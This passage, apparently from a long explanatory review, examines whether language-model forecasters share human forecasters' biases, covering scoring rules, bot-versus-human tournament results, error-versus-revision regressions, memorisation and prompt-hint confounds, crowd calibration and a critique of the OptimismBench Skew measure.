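# Do language model forecasters reproduce human forecasters' characteristic biases?

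## Human forecasters, language model forecasters and how accurate each is

A forecast is a statement about something nobody can yet observe, such as a company's profit next quarter, next year's inflation rate or the winner of an election. Psychologists and economists have compared many forecasts with what then happened and found that people err in consistent ways. They expect good outcomes too often, stay too close to the first number they saw, project recent trends too far, revise too little when news arrives, misjudge how sure they should be, and follow one another. Forecast errors are bias when they lean the same way on average and noise when they scatter evenly around the truth.

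Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make forecasts too. They learned from text that people wrote, some of it by forecasters, so they may have picked up human biases. They may also have different biases, or fewer. To find out, researchers compare the models with three groups of people whose jobs and motives differ a good deal.

### Three groups of human forecasters

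Analysts, most of them at banks and brokerages, forecast companies' revenue, earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) and share prices. Data firms average their forecasts into a "consensus" for each company. Every quarter, investors push the share price up if the company beats the consensus and down if it misses, according to *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026).

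With so much at stake, an analyst may publish a forecast that differs from what they privately believe. The analyst's bank may want the company's business, and the analyst may want to keep their access to the company's managers. Both are reasons to publish a high forecast when the result is a year away. In the last weeks before a result, the pressure can reverse, because managers like a target they can beat. Readers can't tell this strategic optimism from an honest mistake by the published forecast alone.

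The second group is professional economists. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of them from banks, consultancies and universities to forecast output, unemployment, inflation and interest rates for its Survey of Professional Forecasters, which dates from 1968. The bank publishes each panellist's answers under a number instead of a name, so panellists gain little by flattering anyone or standing out. Those motives may still affect some forecasts, since an economist can submit the forecast that their employer already sells to clients.

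Tournament forecasters answer questions such as "Will this company file for a stock listing before 15 March?" on public platforms, and the platform scores every answer. Metaculus is one of the largest of these platforms, and it picks its "Pro" forecasters for their track record and for the clarity of their written reasoning. The term "superforecaster" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. As Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts, Tetlock first found that subject experts predicted barely better than chance, and later described a small group who did much better. Tournament forecasters have the cleanest incentives of the three groups, because their scores depend only on what happens. (A contest that pays only the top few places does tempt people to gamble on extreme probabilities.)

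Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to run too high, and some analysts inflate theirs to gain access to management. A language model has no bonus, clients or career to protect, so it would not share that motive, but it could still learn to forecast too high from those analysts. Maithra Raghu, who runs the financial AI startup Samaya, raised this concern with Roberts, saying that the company will probably add analysts' notes to its training data and that the notes could bias the system.

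### How a language model produces a forecast

Developers first train a base model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting it until it is good at assigning probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and, in recent models, writes out a chain of reasoning first. Neither stage has to involve forecasting events. When a user asks for the chance of an election result, the model generates "35%" the same way it generates any other text.

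The rest happens in the software around the model. Metaculus runs dozens of in-house bots that differ mainly in which model they call, and has published the procedure they follow. The bot first runs a news search, because the model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. It then puts the question, the exact rules for settling it and a summary of the news into a prompt of about thirty lines. The model must then give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and finally a probability. The bot repeats this five times, since a model's answers vary from run to run, and submits an aggregate of the five.

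The prompt includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", so a bot that leans towards predicting no change may be following its instructions, and a test of the bot is partly a test of the prompt. Averaging the five runs reduces the noise between them but does not remove errors they all share, including any bias.

Specialist firms build more elaborate systems. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. Some builders add recalibration, a statistical correction of the finished probabilities. Extra reasoning also seems to help. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models in standard and higher-reasoning versions, and the higher-reasoning version scored better for all eight.

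### Scoring a probability

The commonest measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the stated probability, square the result, and average over the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 60% to three events, of which only the first happens:

- first event: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- second event: (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09
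- third event: (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36

The sum is 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.163. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Because the error is squared, forecasters who care about their average score do best by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so reporting a higher or lower number makes the expected score worse. Analysts who publish earnings forecasts have no comparable incentive to report what they believe.

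### The standing in late 2026

Metaculus has run contests between bots and its professional forecasters since 2024, in a series it now calls FutureEval. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. One team is made up of the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions, and the other of ten professionals. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The professionals get three days per question and can read each other's comments. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

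The head-to-head score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what happened, divided by the professionals' probability for it. If the bots said 70%, the professionals said 80% and the event occurred, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13. Had it not occurred, they would have scored 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about +41. Zero means equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for all six seasons:

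| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically put about 18% less probability on what happened than the professionals did. At −1.25 the shortfall is about 1%, and at −0.26 it is about 0.3%. The gap narrowed as the models and the software around them improved. Bot makers could update their systems during the spring season, and the ten highest-placed outside makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model.

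Bots were not significantly behind humans in the spring, but this does not show that they were equal. The result rests on 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is consistent with a modest human lead or a small bot lead. In summer 2026, four individual professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to a team does not always improve its score, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

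The other main measure is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A one-sided test of equal accuracy between the leading system, Cassi AI's, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41.

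ForecastBench now reports an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for question difficulty. The three-question example above would score about 60 before adjustment. Harford reported in October 2026 that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general models without special tuning a little above 61. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts the general models about six months behind the specialised ones.

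The ForecastBench comparison is weakened by the fact that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The institute acknowledges this limitation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism and adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in practice they discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but its description of the design is fair.

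On the market questions, forecasters could see the market's price as it stood ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores and found that ForecastBench's own baseline models earned 51.5 index points on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, and on the 57 of their market questions that had been settled, they did better than the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 against its 0.100. For most of the models, then, accuracy on these questions comes largely from a human crowd's price, and their forecasts are likely to reproduce any bias in it.

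Evidence is thinner for company revenue and earnings, which analysts forecast. For Roberts, Samaya forecast third-quarter revenue or earnings for 50 large companies in autumn 2026, at least a day before each announcement. Its forecast was closer than the consensus for 40 of them. The test covered only one quarter and one vendor, though the forecasts were on record before the results. The AI system and the market were evenly matched on interest rates, which the survey economists also forecast. According to Good Judgment's summary of a *Financial Times* backtest (a test on outcomes already known), the system predicted US central bank decisions as well as the market did, but it relied heavily on market prices.

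### Equal scores, different errors

Near-equal accuracy doesn't show whether language models share human forecasters' biases, because the Brier score squares each error, which removes its sign. For example, one forecaster might give each of ten events a 70% chance, and another might give each 30%. If five of the events happen, both forecasters are off by 0.3 on five events and by 0.7 on the other five, so both have a Brier score of 0.29. But the average error (outcome minus forecast) is −0.2 for the first forecaster, who overestimates, and +0.2 for the second, who underestimates.

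Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average, so a forecaster with a large bias and little noise can do as well on this measure as one with no bias and a lot of noise. There may have been some difference of this sort between the professionals and the bots in the spring 2026 tournament. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, according to Metaculus, but the totals were close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

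Nor does a difference in accuracy imply a difference in bias. Roberts prints the consensus, the AI forecast and the result for five of the 50 companies. The errors, again as outcome minus forecast, are these:

| Company and measure | Result | Consensus error | Samaya error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue ($ billion) | 34.31 | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| UPS, earnings per share ($) | 1.67 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
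| Palantir, revenue ($ billion) | 2.31 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share ($) | 0.69 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share ($) | 1.56 | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Samaya was closer than the analysts in four cases out of five, but whenever it missed, it erred in the same direction as they did. This doesn't prove a shared bias, because there were only five companies, chosen by a journalist, and an unforeseeable surprise would push both errors the same way. The count of 40 wins in 50 provides no evidence about a shared bias, because it records only which forecast was closer.

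The human and AI forecasters do seem to have erred in the same direction about AI progress. Alexander reports that the best of both have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year at 5%.

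## How a shared bias is measured, and what can be mistaken for one

The claim that a language model shares a human bias may mean that its errors are in the same direction as people's, that they also grow and shrink under the same conditions, or that they have the same cause. Each version is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

### From the same direction to the same reason

Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to run too high. To show that a model errs in the same direction, a researcher needs forecasts from the analysts and the model for the same companies, made on the same date from the same information. The researcher then averages the signed errors (outcome minus forecast) separately for the analysts and the model, and both averages should be negative by more than chance would produce. The forecasts have to cover many quarters, because an unforeseen recession can make even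 unbiased forecasters look optimistic about many companies at once.

A high correlation between two forecasters' errors is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it seems. Both errors are measured against the same outcomes, so they are correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, and two people each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but that number means little unless it is compared with the correlation that shared outcomes alone would produce.

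Testing whether a model's bias varies with conditions as people's does requires comparing how each changes from one condition to another. If a model shares analysts' pattern, its forecasts should be too high a year before the result and become accurate or too low as the date approaches. The test should also include a condition in which people show no bias. If the model's forecasts are too high there as well, it has a more general tendency that overlaps with the human bias.

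To show that a model and human forecasters share a bias for the same reason, a researcher has to remove the suspected cause and see whether the bias goes away. If a model's forecasts, like analysts' forecasts, turn low in the last weeks before a result, the model probably learned the pattern from analysts' published numbers, since it has no managers to please. Retraining it without those numbers should then remove the bias from its forecasts, while changing how banks pay analysts should remove the bias only from the analysts' forecasts.

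### Regressing the error on the revision

Many of the claims about overreaction and underreaction rest on a test that the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published in 2015. A researcher can run it without knowing what the rational forecast would have been. The idea is that a forecaster who makes full use of the news leaves an error that nobody could have predicted from the forecaster's own revision. The researcher collects pairs of forecasts of the same quantity, made at two dates, and estimates

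outcome − new forecast = *α* + *β* × (new forecast − previous forecast) + residual.

Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast of next year's inflation from 2% to 3%. If outcomes after such revisions average 3.5%, the average error is +0.5 points for a revision of +1 point. If average errors are proportional to revisions, *α* is zero and the slope *β* is +0.5. The forecaster underreacted, moving 1 point when the news justified 1.5. If outcomes average 2.5% instead, the slope is −0.5 and the forecaster overreacted, moving twice as far as the news justified. A slope of zero means the revisions were the right size on average.

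A constant bias affects *α* but not *β*. If a forecaster's predictions are always half a point too high but are revised correctly, *α* is −0.5 and *β* is zero, so the regression can distinguish a constant bias from slow updating.

Comparing forecast revisions with forecast errors can mislead when the forecasts are averages. For example, everyone on a panel might expect inflation of 2% when it will be 4%. Each panellist then receives a private signal, and the signals scatter evenly around 4%. Each knows that their signal is unreliable, so they sensibly move their forecast only halfway towards it. The scatter cancels in the average, so the consensus rises to 3%, with a revision of +1 and an error of +1. The consensus has underreacted, although nobody on the panel did. A researcher who compares one model with a consensus of economists may therefore find a difference that isn't caused by how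 either responds to news. Averaging many runs of the model doesn't recreate the panel, because every run uses the same information.

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) was an early use of this regression on a language model. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 the headlines of 300 randomly chosen *Wall Street Journal* articles for each month from 1984 to 2021. The prompt asked whether the news in each headline would increase or decrease a series such as consumer prices or industrial production, and allowed the model to answer that it was uncertain. The index for each month is the number of increases minus the number of decreases, divided by the sum of the two. A month with 30 increases, 20 decreases and 250 uncertain answers would score 0.2.

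An index like this is not in percentage points, so subtracting it from the outcome gives no meaningful error. Bybee ran the regressions with both the index and the revisions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that GPT-3.5's answers matched the underreaction in the survey's consensus. This is indirect evidence that the model and the economists are biased in the same direction, but it gives little indication of why. As Bybee points out, the deviation could come from the model, which reacts to a given kind of news in a fixed way, or from the articles, if journalists already write in a way that extrapolates or underplays events. GPT-3.5 also saw each headline alone, with no earlier forecast to revise, so if the economists underreact because they are slow to give up an old view, the model can't be underreacting for the same reason.

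### Noise that looks like overreaction

The new forecast appears on both sides of the regression, because the error is the outcome minus the new forecast and the revision is the new forecast minus the old one. Suppose the best forecast is 3 at both dates, but the model answers 3 the first time and 3.4 the second, only because its answers vary from run to run. The extra 0.4 raises the revision by 0.4 and lowers the error by the same amount. Over many questions, upward revisions go with negative errors, so the model appears to overreact to news even if its answers are only inconsistent.

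The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the model's underlying forecasts be rational, let its justified revisions have variance *R*, and let each answer carry independent noise with variance *N*. The noise contributes −*N* to the covariance between error and revision, and since both answers are noisy, the variance of the revision is *R* + 2*N*. The estimated slope is

−*N* / (*R* + 2*N*).

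With *R* = 1 and *N* = 0.25, the measured slope is about −0.17, though the true slope is zero. Noise alone cannot push the slope below −0.5 in this setting, so a more negative slope would need another explanation. Noise can also hide a real bias. If the underlying forecasts have a slope of +0.5 and *N* is 0.5, the measured slope is zero and a model that underreacts appears rational.

Averaging five runs at each date reduces *N* from 0.25 to 0.05 and the false slope from −0.17 to about −0.05. A researcher can also compute the error from one set of runs and the revision from another, so that they don't share the same noise. Noise then still biases the slope toward zero but can no longer give it the wrong sign. People's forecasts also contain noise, so a fair comparison corrects for it in both.

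### Outcomes the model remembers

Researchers like to test models on past events because there are many of them and their outcomes are known. But if a model was trained on text written after an event, that text may have included the outcome. When the model repeats that outcome, its error is close to zero, which hides any bias in how it forecasts.

A faint memory can do something odder. Say the best forecast rises from 2 to 3, and the outcome is then 4 half the time and 2 half the time. A rational forecaster has an average error of zero. Now let memory pull a model's second forecast halfway to the outcome, so that it answers 3.5 before the high outcomes and 2.5 before the low ones. Its revisions are +1.5 and +0.5, and its errors are +0.5 and −0.5. Errors rise one for one with revisions, which gives a slope of +1. By the usual reading the model underreacts badly, but in truth it has seen part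 of the answer. (If memory pulls the first forecast just as strongly, the effect cancels.)

Bybee ran two checks for whether GPT-3.5 was using knowledge of later events. First, its answers still correlated with the human surveys on articles from after September 2021, when its training data ended. Second, the economists' revisions explained its answers better than the eventual outcomes did, whereas a model that knew the outcomes should have tracked them. The first check is more convincing because it also rules out memory of the surveys themselves, but it can have covered little more than a year and a half, since Bybee was writing in April 2023.

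*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested whether models remembered the outcomes of the questions they were forecasting. It put 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket to four Claude models and two Qwen models, with no news search, and compared questions settled by the end of 2024 with questions settled from 30 June 2025 on. If the Claude models remembered outcomes, they should have done better on the older questions, but they did worse. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a Brier score of 0.211 on the older questions and 0.183 on the newer ones. The Qwen models also did worse on the older questions. Their training data ended around October 2023, so they had little chance to remember either set, and the older questions were probably just harder.

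Li and colleagues report a result that they interpret as a sign of memory. For the Claude models, heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones in the older set but were harder in the newer set, as one would expect if models remember famous events better. But the larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, and memory is a poor explanation for its results. The dividing line between the sets is also doubtful, because Li and colleagues based it on the earliest of the Claude models' training cutoffs. By their own listing, Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, so it could have covered some of the "new" events.

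Li and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, also by a Li and colleagues, which found that telling a model to forget the result, with an instruction such as "answer as if it were March 2020", does not reproduce real ignorance. One reason may be that a model trained on data that includes the result has to estimate how unsure an ignorant forecaster would have been. If the estimate is wrong, the researcher will record overconfidence or hedging that would not appear in a real forecast.

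### Familiar experiments and prompts that reveal their purpose

The test may also have been in the model's training data. Psychology's best-known experiments appear in thousands of textbooks and web pages, usually with both the typical wrong answer and the right one. In one experiment, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A model may avoid this mistake only because its training data included the answer to this puzzle, or make it because it is reproducing descriptions of what people usually say. Changing the names and settings helps, as long as the logical structure is also new to the model.

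A hint about how a model's answer will be used can change the answer, even when no famous experiment is involved. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls and asked it to score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. In half of the tests, the prompt contained one extra sentence saying that the score would later help to predict the company's share returns for that month. Everything else stayed the same.

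Cao and colleagues then sorted the companies into five groups by score and measured how far the shares of the top group outperformed those of the bottom group. The extra sentence made this gap substantially larger for months before the model's knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023, but the advantage disappeared for later months. The sentence probably steered the model towards patterns it had absorbed about which companies later did well, because if it had improved the model's reading of transcripts, the benefit would have lasted. The result for later months is less certain because it rests on 15 months of data, compared with 21 before the cutoff, and both results come from only one small model.

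A prompt that mentions optimism, or announces a comparison with Wall Street analysts, may produce part of the bias it is meant to detect. Cao and colleagues recommend prompts that give no hint of how the answers will be used. Researchers can hide that purpose when they ask for a sentiment score, but not when they ask for a forecast. They can still copy Cao and colleagues' design and vary one sentence of the prompt at a time to see how much the answers change.

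### Artificial series, anonymised records and live questions

One way to keep a model from relying on memory is to test it on invented data, which have no real outcome to remember. In the experiments described in the section on extrapolation, a computer generates a series of numbers by a known rule and the model has to continue it. The researcher can then calculate the rational benchmark exactly, which is almost never possible with real events. But the numbers come without any information about an industry, its management or the news, so a model that projects them too far may behave differently when it is given a company's accounts and a page of reporting.

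Anonymised records keep more real-world detail. The researcher takes actual accounts, removes names and dates, and perhaps multiplies every figure by a constant. This also removes information that a human analyst would legitimately use, such as that the company sells toys and earns most of its profit at Christmas. If the analysts knew the company's name and the model did not, a difference in their errors may come from the difference in information. Anonymising can also fail, because an unusual sales pattern may identify a well-known company.

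Questions about future events are the safest way to keep a model from answering from memory, which is why *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps adding new ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the first half of that year, reports that most claims that bots equal the best human forecasters came from backtests, which use questions about past events, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced those results.

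Live questions take time to settle and yield small samples. Suppose events to which a forecaster gives 70% really happen 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that error at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 170 settled questions, all with forecasts of 70%. Human forecasts are even scarcer. *FutureEval spring results* reports that only a third of the bots' questions in the spring 2026 tournament were also put to the professionals. Even the overall summer comparison was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.935 according to Wilson. Testing whether the errors of bots and people vary under the same conditions means splitting such a sample by topic or horizon, which makes it smaller still.

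A researcher cannot rerun the world with one fact changed, but can change the question, for example by asking for the probability of an event and of its opposite. The next section uses pairs of questions like these.

A live test also has to hide human forecasts from the model, as Metaculus's tournaments do and ForecastBench's market questions do not. Dominus found one model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A model that copies a price errs in the same direction as the crowd, under the same conditions, without forming its own judgement.

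### Can a human crowd serve as the standard?

An open question has no outcome to compare a forecast with, so one could treat the crowd's probability as the right answer and call any departure from it a bias. The best evidence for doing so is a paper by Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, published in *PNAS* in October 2026 (preprint titled *The knowability of the future*). It examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, spanning ten years and twelve subject areas. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability.

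The main result is that the crowds were well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time (Tabarrok, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026). Calibration was good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to a summary on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, 2026). Accuracy improved after that mainly because the crowds got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

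Calibration on its own is a low bar, as Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every match would be perfectly calibrated and would tell nobody anything. A standard way of splitting the Brier score separates the two qualities:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how much that frequency varies from one stated probability to another, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. The score is miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty, and lower is better. Suppose half of all events happen. A forecaster who always answers 50% has a miscalibration of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.25, for a score of 0.25. A second forecaster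 answers 90% for half of the events, which happen 80% of the time, and 10% for the rest, which happen 20% of the time. This forecaster is overconfident, with a miscalibration of 0.01, but has a resolution of 0.09 and so a better score of 0.17.

Good calibration over a million forecasts can also hide errors that cancel out. The platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events related to elections. A model that gave war a lower probability than Polymarket did might be correcting the crowd's bias, but a researcher who used the market price as the standard would count the correction as an error. Even these subject areas may be too broad, since Alexander reports underestimates of AI progress, the opposite of the result for technology as a whole.

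Some crowds forecast poorly. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) notes that the traders typically lack training in epidemiology. Crowds with relevant expertise can also be wrong. *Predicting replicability* pooled forecasts, most of them by social scientists, of whether 103 published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. The prediction markets were right about 73% of the findings, but their average probability of replication was about ten percentage points too high.

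Simple averages of people's probabilities are also often too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at 50%, each finds a different, independent piece of evidence, and each rationally moves to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, which gives about 84%. Pushing the average away from 50% corrects for this, but *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* (2024) warns that the correction can increase the error when everyone started from the same biased estimate. A model that had read both pieces of evidence and answered 84% would look overconfident compared with the crowd, and only the outcomes of many such questions could show that it was right.

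## Optimism and the tendency to answer yes

Optimism means giving good outcomes more probability than the evidence warrants, and a yes-lean means overestimating the probability of whatever event the question names. Both lead a forecaster to give too high a probability when asked "Will the firm stay solvent?", so a researcher who asks only that question can't tell them apart. When asked "Will the firm default?", an optimist gives too low a probability, while a forecaster with a yes-lean still gives one that is too high.

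Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of default. Five forecasters might answer like this:

| Forecaster | Default | Solvency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Optimist | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Pessimist | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Leans yes | 40% | 80% | 120% |
| Leans no | 20% | 60% | 80% |

Let *s* be the probability of solvency that the evidence supports, in per cent, and let *o* and *y* be the forecaster's optimism and yes-lean, in percentage points. The answer about solvency is *s* + *o* + *y*, and the answer about default is 100 − *s* − *o* + *y*. The two answers add up to 100 + 2*y*, because the optimism cancels out. A researcher can therefore measure the yes-lean from the two answers without knowing what happened to the firm. To measure optimism, the researcher needs to know either *s* or the outcomes of many similar cases.

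A forecaster who hedges by pulling every probability towards 50% might also answer 40% and 60% here, as the pessimist does. The two differ only on firms that will probably default, where the hedger's answers are too hopeful.

### Why analysts forecast too high

There is good evidence that optimism helps analysts' careers. The economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik reported in 2003 that, among equally accurate analysts, those who forecast above the consensus were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when the analyst's own firm had underwritten the company's shares. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found in 2004 that forecasts fell most steeply, from high early on to beatable later, when the company or its managers sold shares after the results. This link to share sales is hard to explain as honest error.

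Published forecasts can also be too high on average even when no analyst deliberately inflates a number. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien showed in 1997 that analysts tend to start covering companies they view favorably and stop covering those they have come to view unfavorably. The average then leaves out many pessimistic forecasts, which makes it too high. A researcher can make a language model forecast every company on a list, so a model could look less optimistic than analysts merely because it cannot drop a company.

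The psychological explanation is that people are optimistic even when they gain nothing by it. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, college students rated their own chances of good events as above average and of bad events as below average, which cannot be true of most of them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found a similar bias in online prediction markets, which overestimate how often people achieve their own goals even though traders lose by being wrong. The people who set the goals may also trade, perhaps to commit themselves to those goals. However, the bias explains little of these markets' inaccuracy. A correction fitted to older markets of this kind improved the Brier score on newer ones by only about 1.5%.

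A model that learned strategic optimism from analysts' notes should make overly optimistic forecasts mainly about companies. If it learned people's general optimism, it should also be too hopeful about exams, exercise routines and house moves.

### OptimismBench

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used pairs of questions to look for this kind of general optimism. They wrote 60 short scenarios about study, business, work projects, public policy, household matters and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material but is less sure of some topics. The model gives the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate prompt, the probability that the student does not pass. The scenarios name no real people, companies or dates, and reasonable answers range from 20% to 80%. Each model answered each question five or ten times.

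For each scenario, Cho and Koshiyama calculate a score that they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

They label a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 scored above zero and two below, and chance is a poor explanation for any of the 16 results:

| Developer | Average Skew |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
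| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Opus 4.6 −5.1, Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

The scores are a stable property of the models. When the scenarios were translated into six languages, the standard deviation of one model's scores across languages was about 1.5 points, compared with 7.2 points across different models in the same language. Writing "you" or "a close friend" instead of "a person" changed the scores of the models tested by less than two points, so the models were probably not flattering the user. On 15 further items that stated the probability, such as a 25% admission rate, the models repeated the stated number and the bias disappeared.

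### What the score measures

Skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. In the notation above that is 2*y*, so it measures the tendency to answer yes. Optimism that raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount cancels out. If a student has an even chance of passing, a model that answers 80% for passing and 20% for failing is very optimistic but scores zero. A model that answers 60% to both questions scores +20 and counts as optimistic, although it overestimates failure as much as success. The measure gives an equally odd result for one of the paper's sample responses, in which GPT-5.4 gave the exam student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. That response scores −8, which counts as pessimistic.

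A positive score could still come from optimism if the optimism affected only the questions about success. Cho and Koshiyama give six models' average answers to each kind of question, from a run with five answers per question. These averages allow a partial check. The last column below is the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure), which cancels any tendency to answer yes that is equally strong in both answers.

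| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Success, with yes-lean cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 have optimistic Skew scores, yet on average they rated failure as more likely than success. The Skew scores span about 21 points, but the figures in the last column span only about five. Sonnet 4.6 has the most pessimistic Skew score of all 16 models, but its figure in the last column is level with Haiku 4.5's. The six models therefore differ considerably in their tendency to answer yes, but hardly at all in how likely they rate success relative to failure.

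These results don't show whether the models are too hopeful, because the scenarios are invented and have no true probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama call Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate because they average close to 50%, but 50% is only the middle of the scale. If 40% of such students, shops and exercise routines succeeded, all six models would be optimistic, and if 60% did, all six would be pessimistic.

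Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that the paper has no human comparison group either. Support theory, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, holds that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite normally add up to about 100%. If that is true of these scenarios, most of the models have a bias that people don't.

This kind of incoherence may shrink as models grow. Within OpenAI's and Google's ranges, the smaller model had the higher score, but of Mistral's two models, the larger scored higher. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhu and Griffiths in which larger models' probabilities also violated the rules of probability less.

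#### Base models, assistants and a warning

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with the assistants developers made from them. Both models in each pair had the same original training, so a difference in their scores suggests an effect of post-training. The assistant scored 5.6 to 16.2 points lower than the base model in all five Qwen pairs and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher in all four Llama pairs. A small Gemma model's score rose from −17.5 to +36.0, and a Mistral model's fell by 2.8 points.

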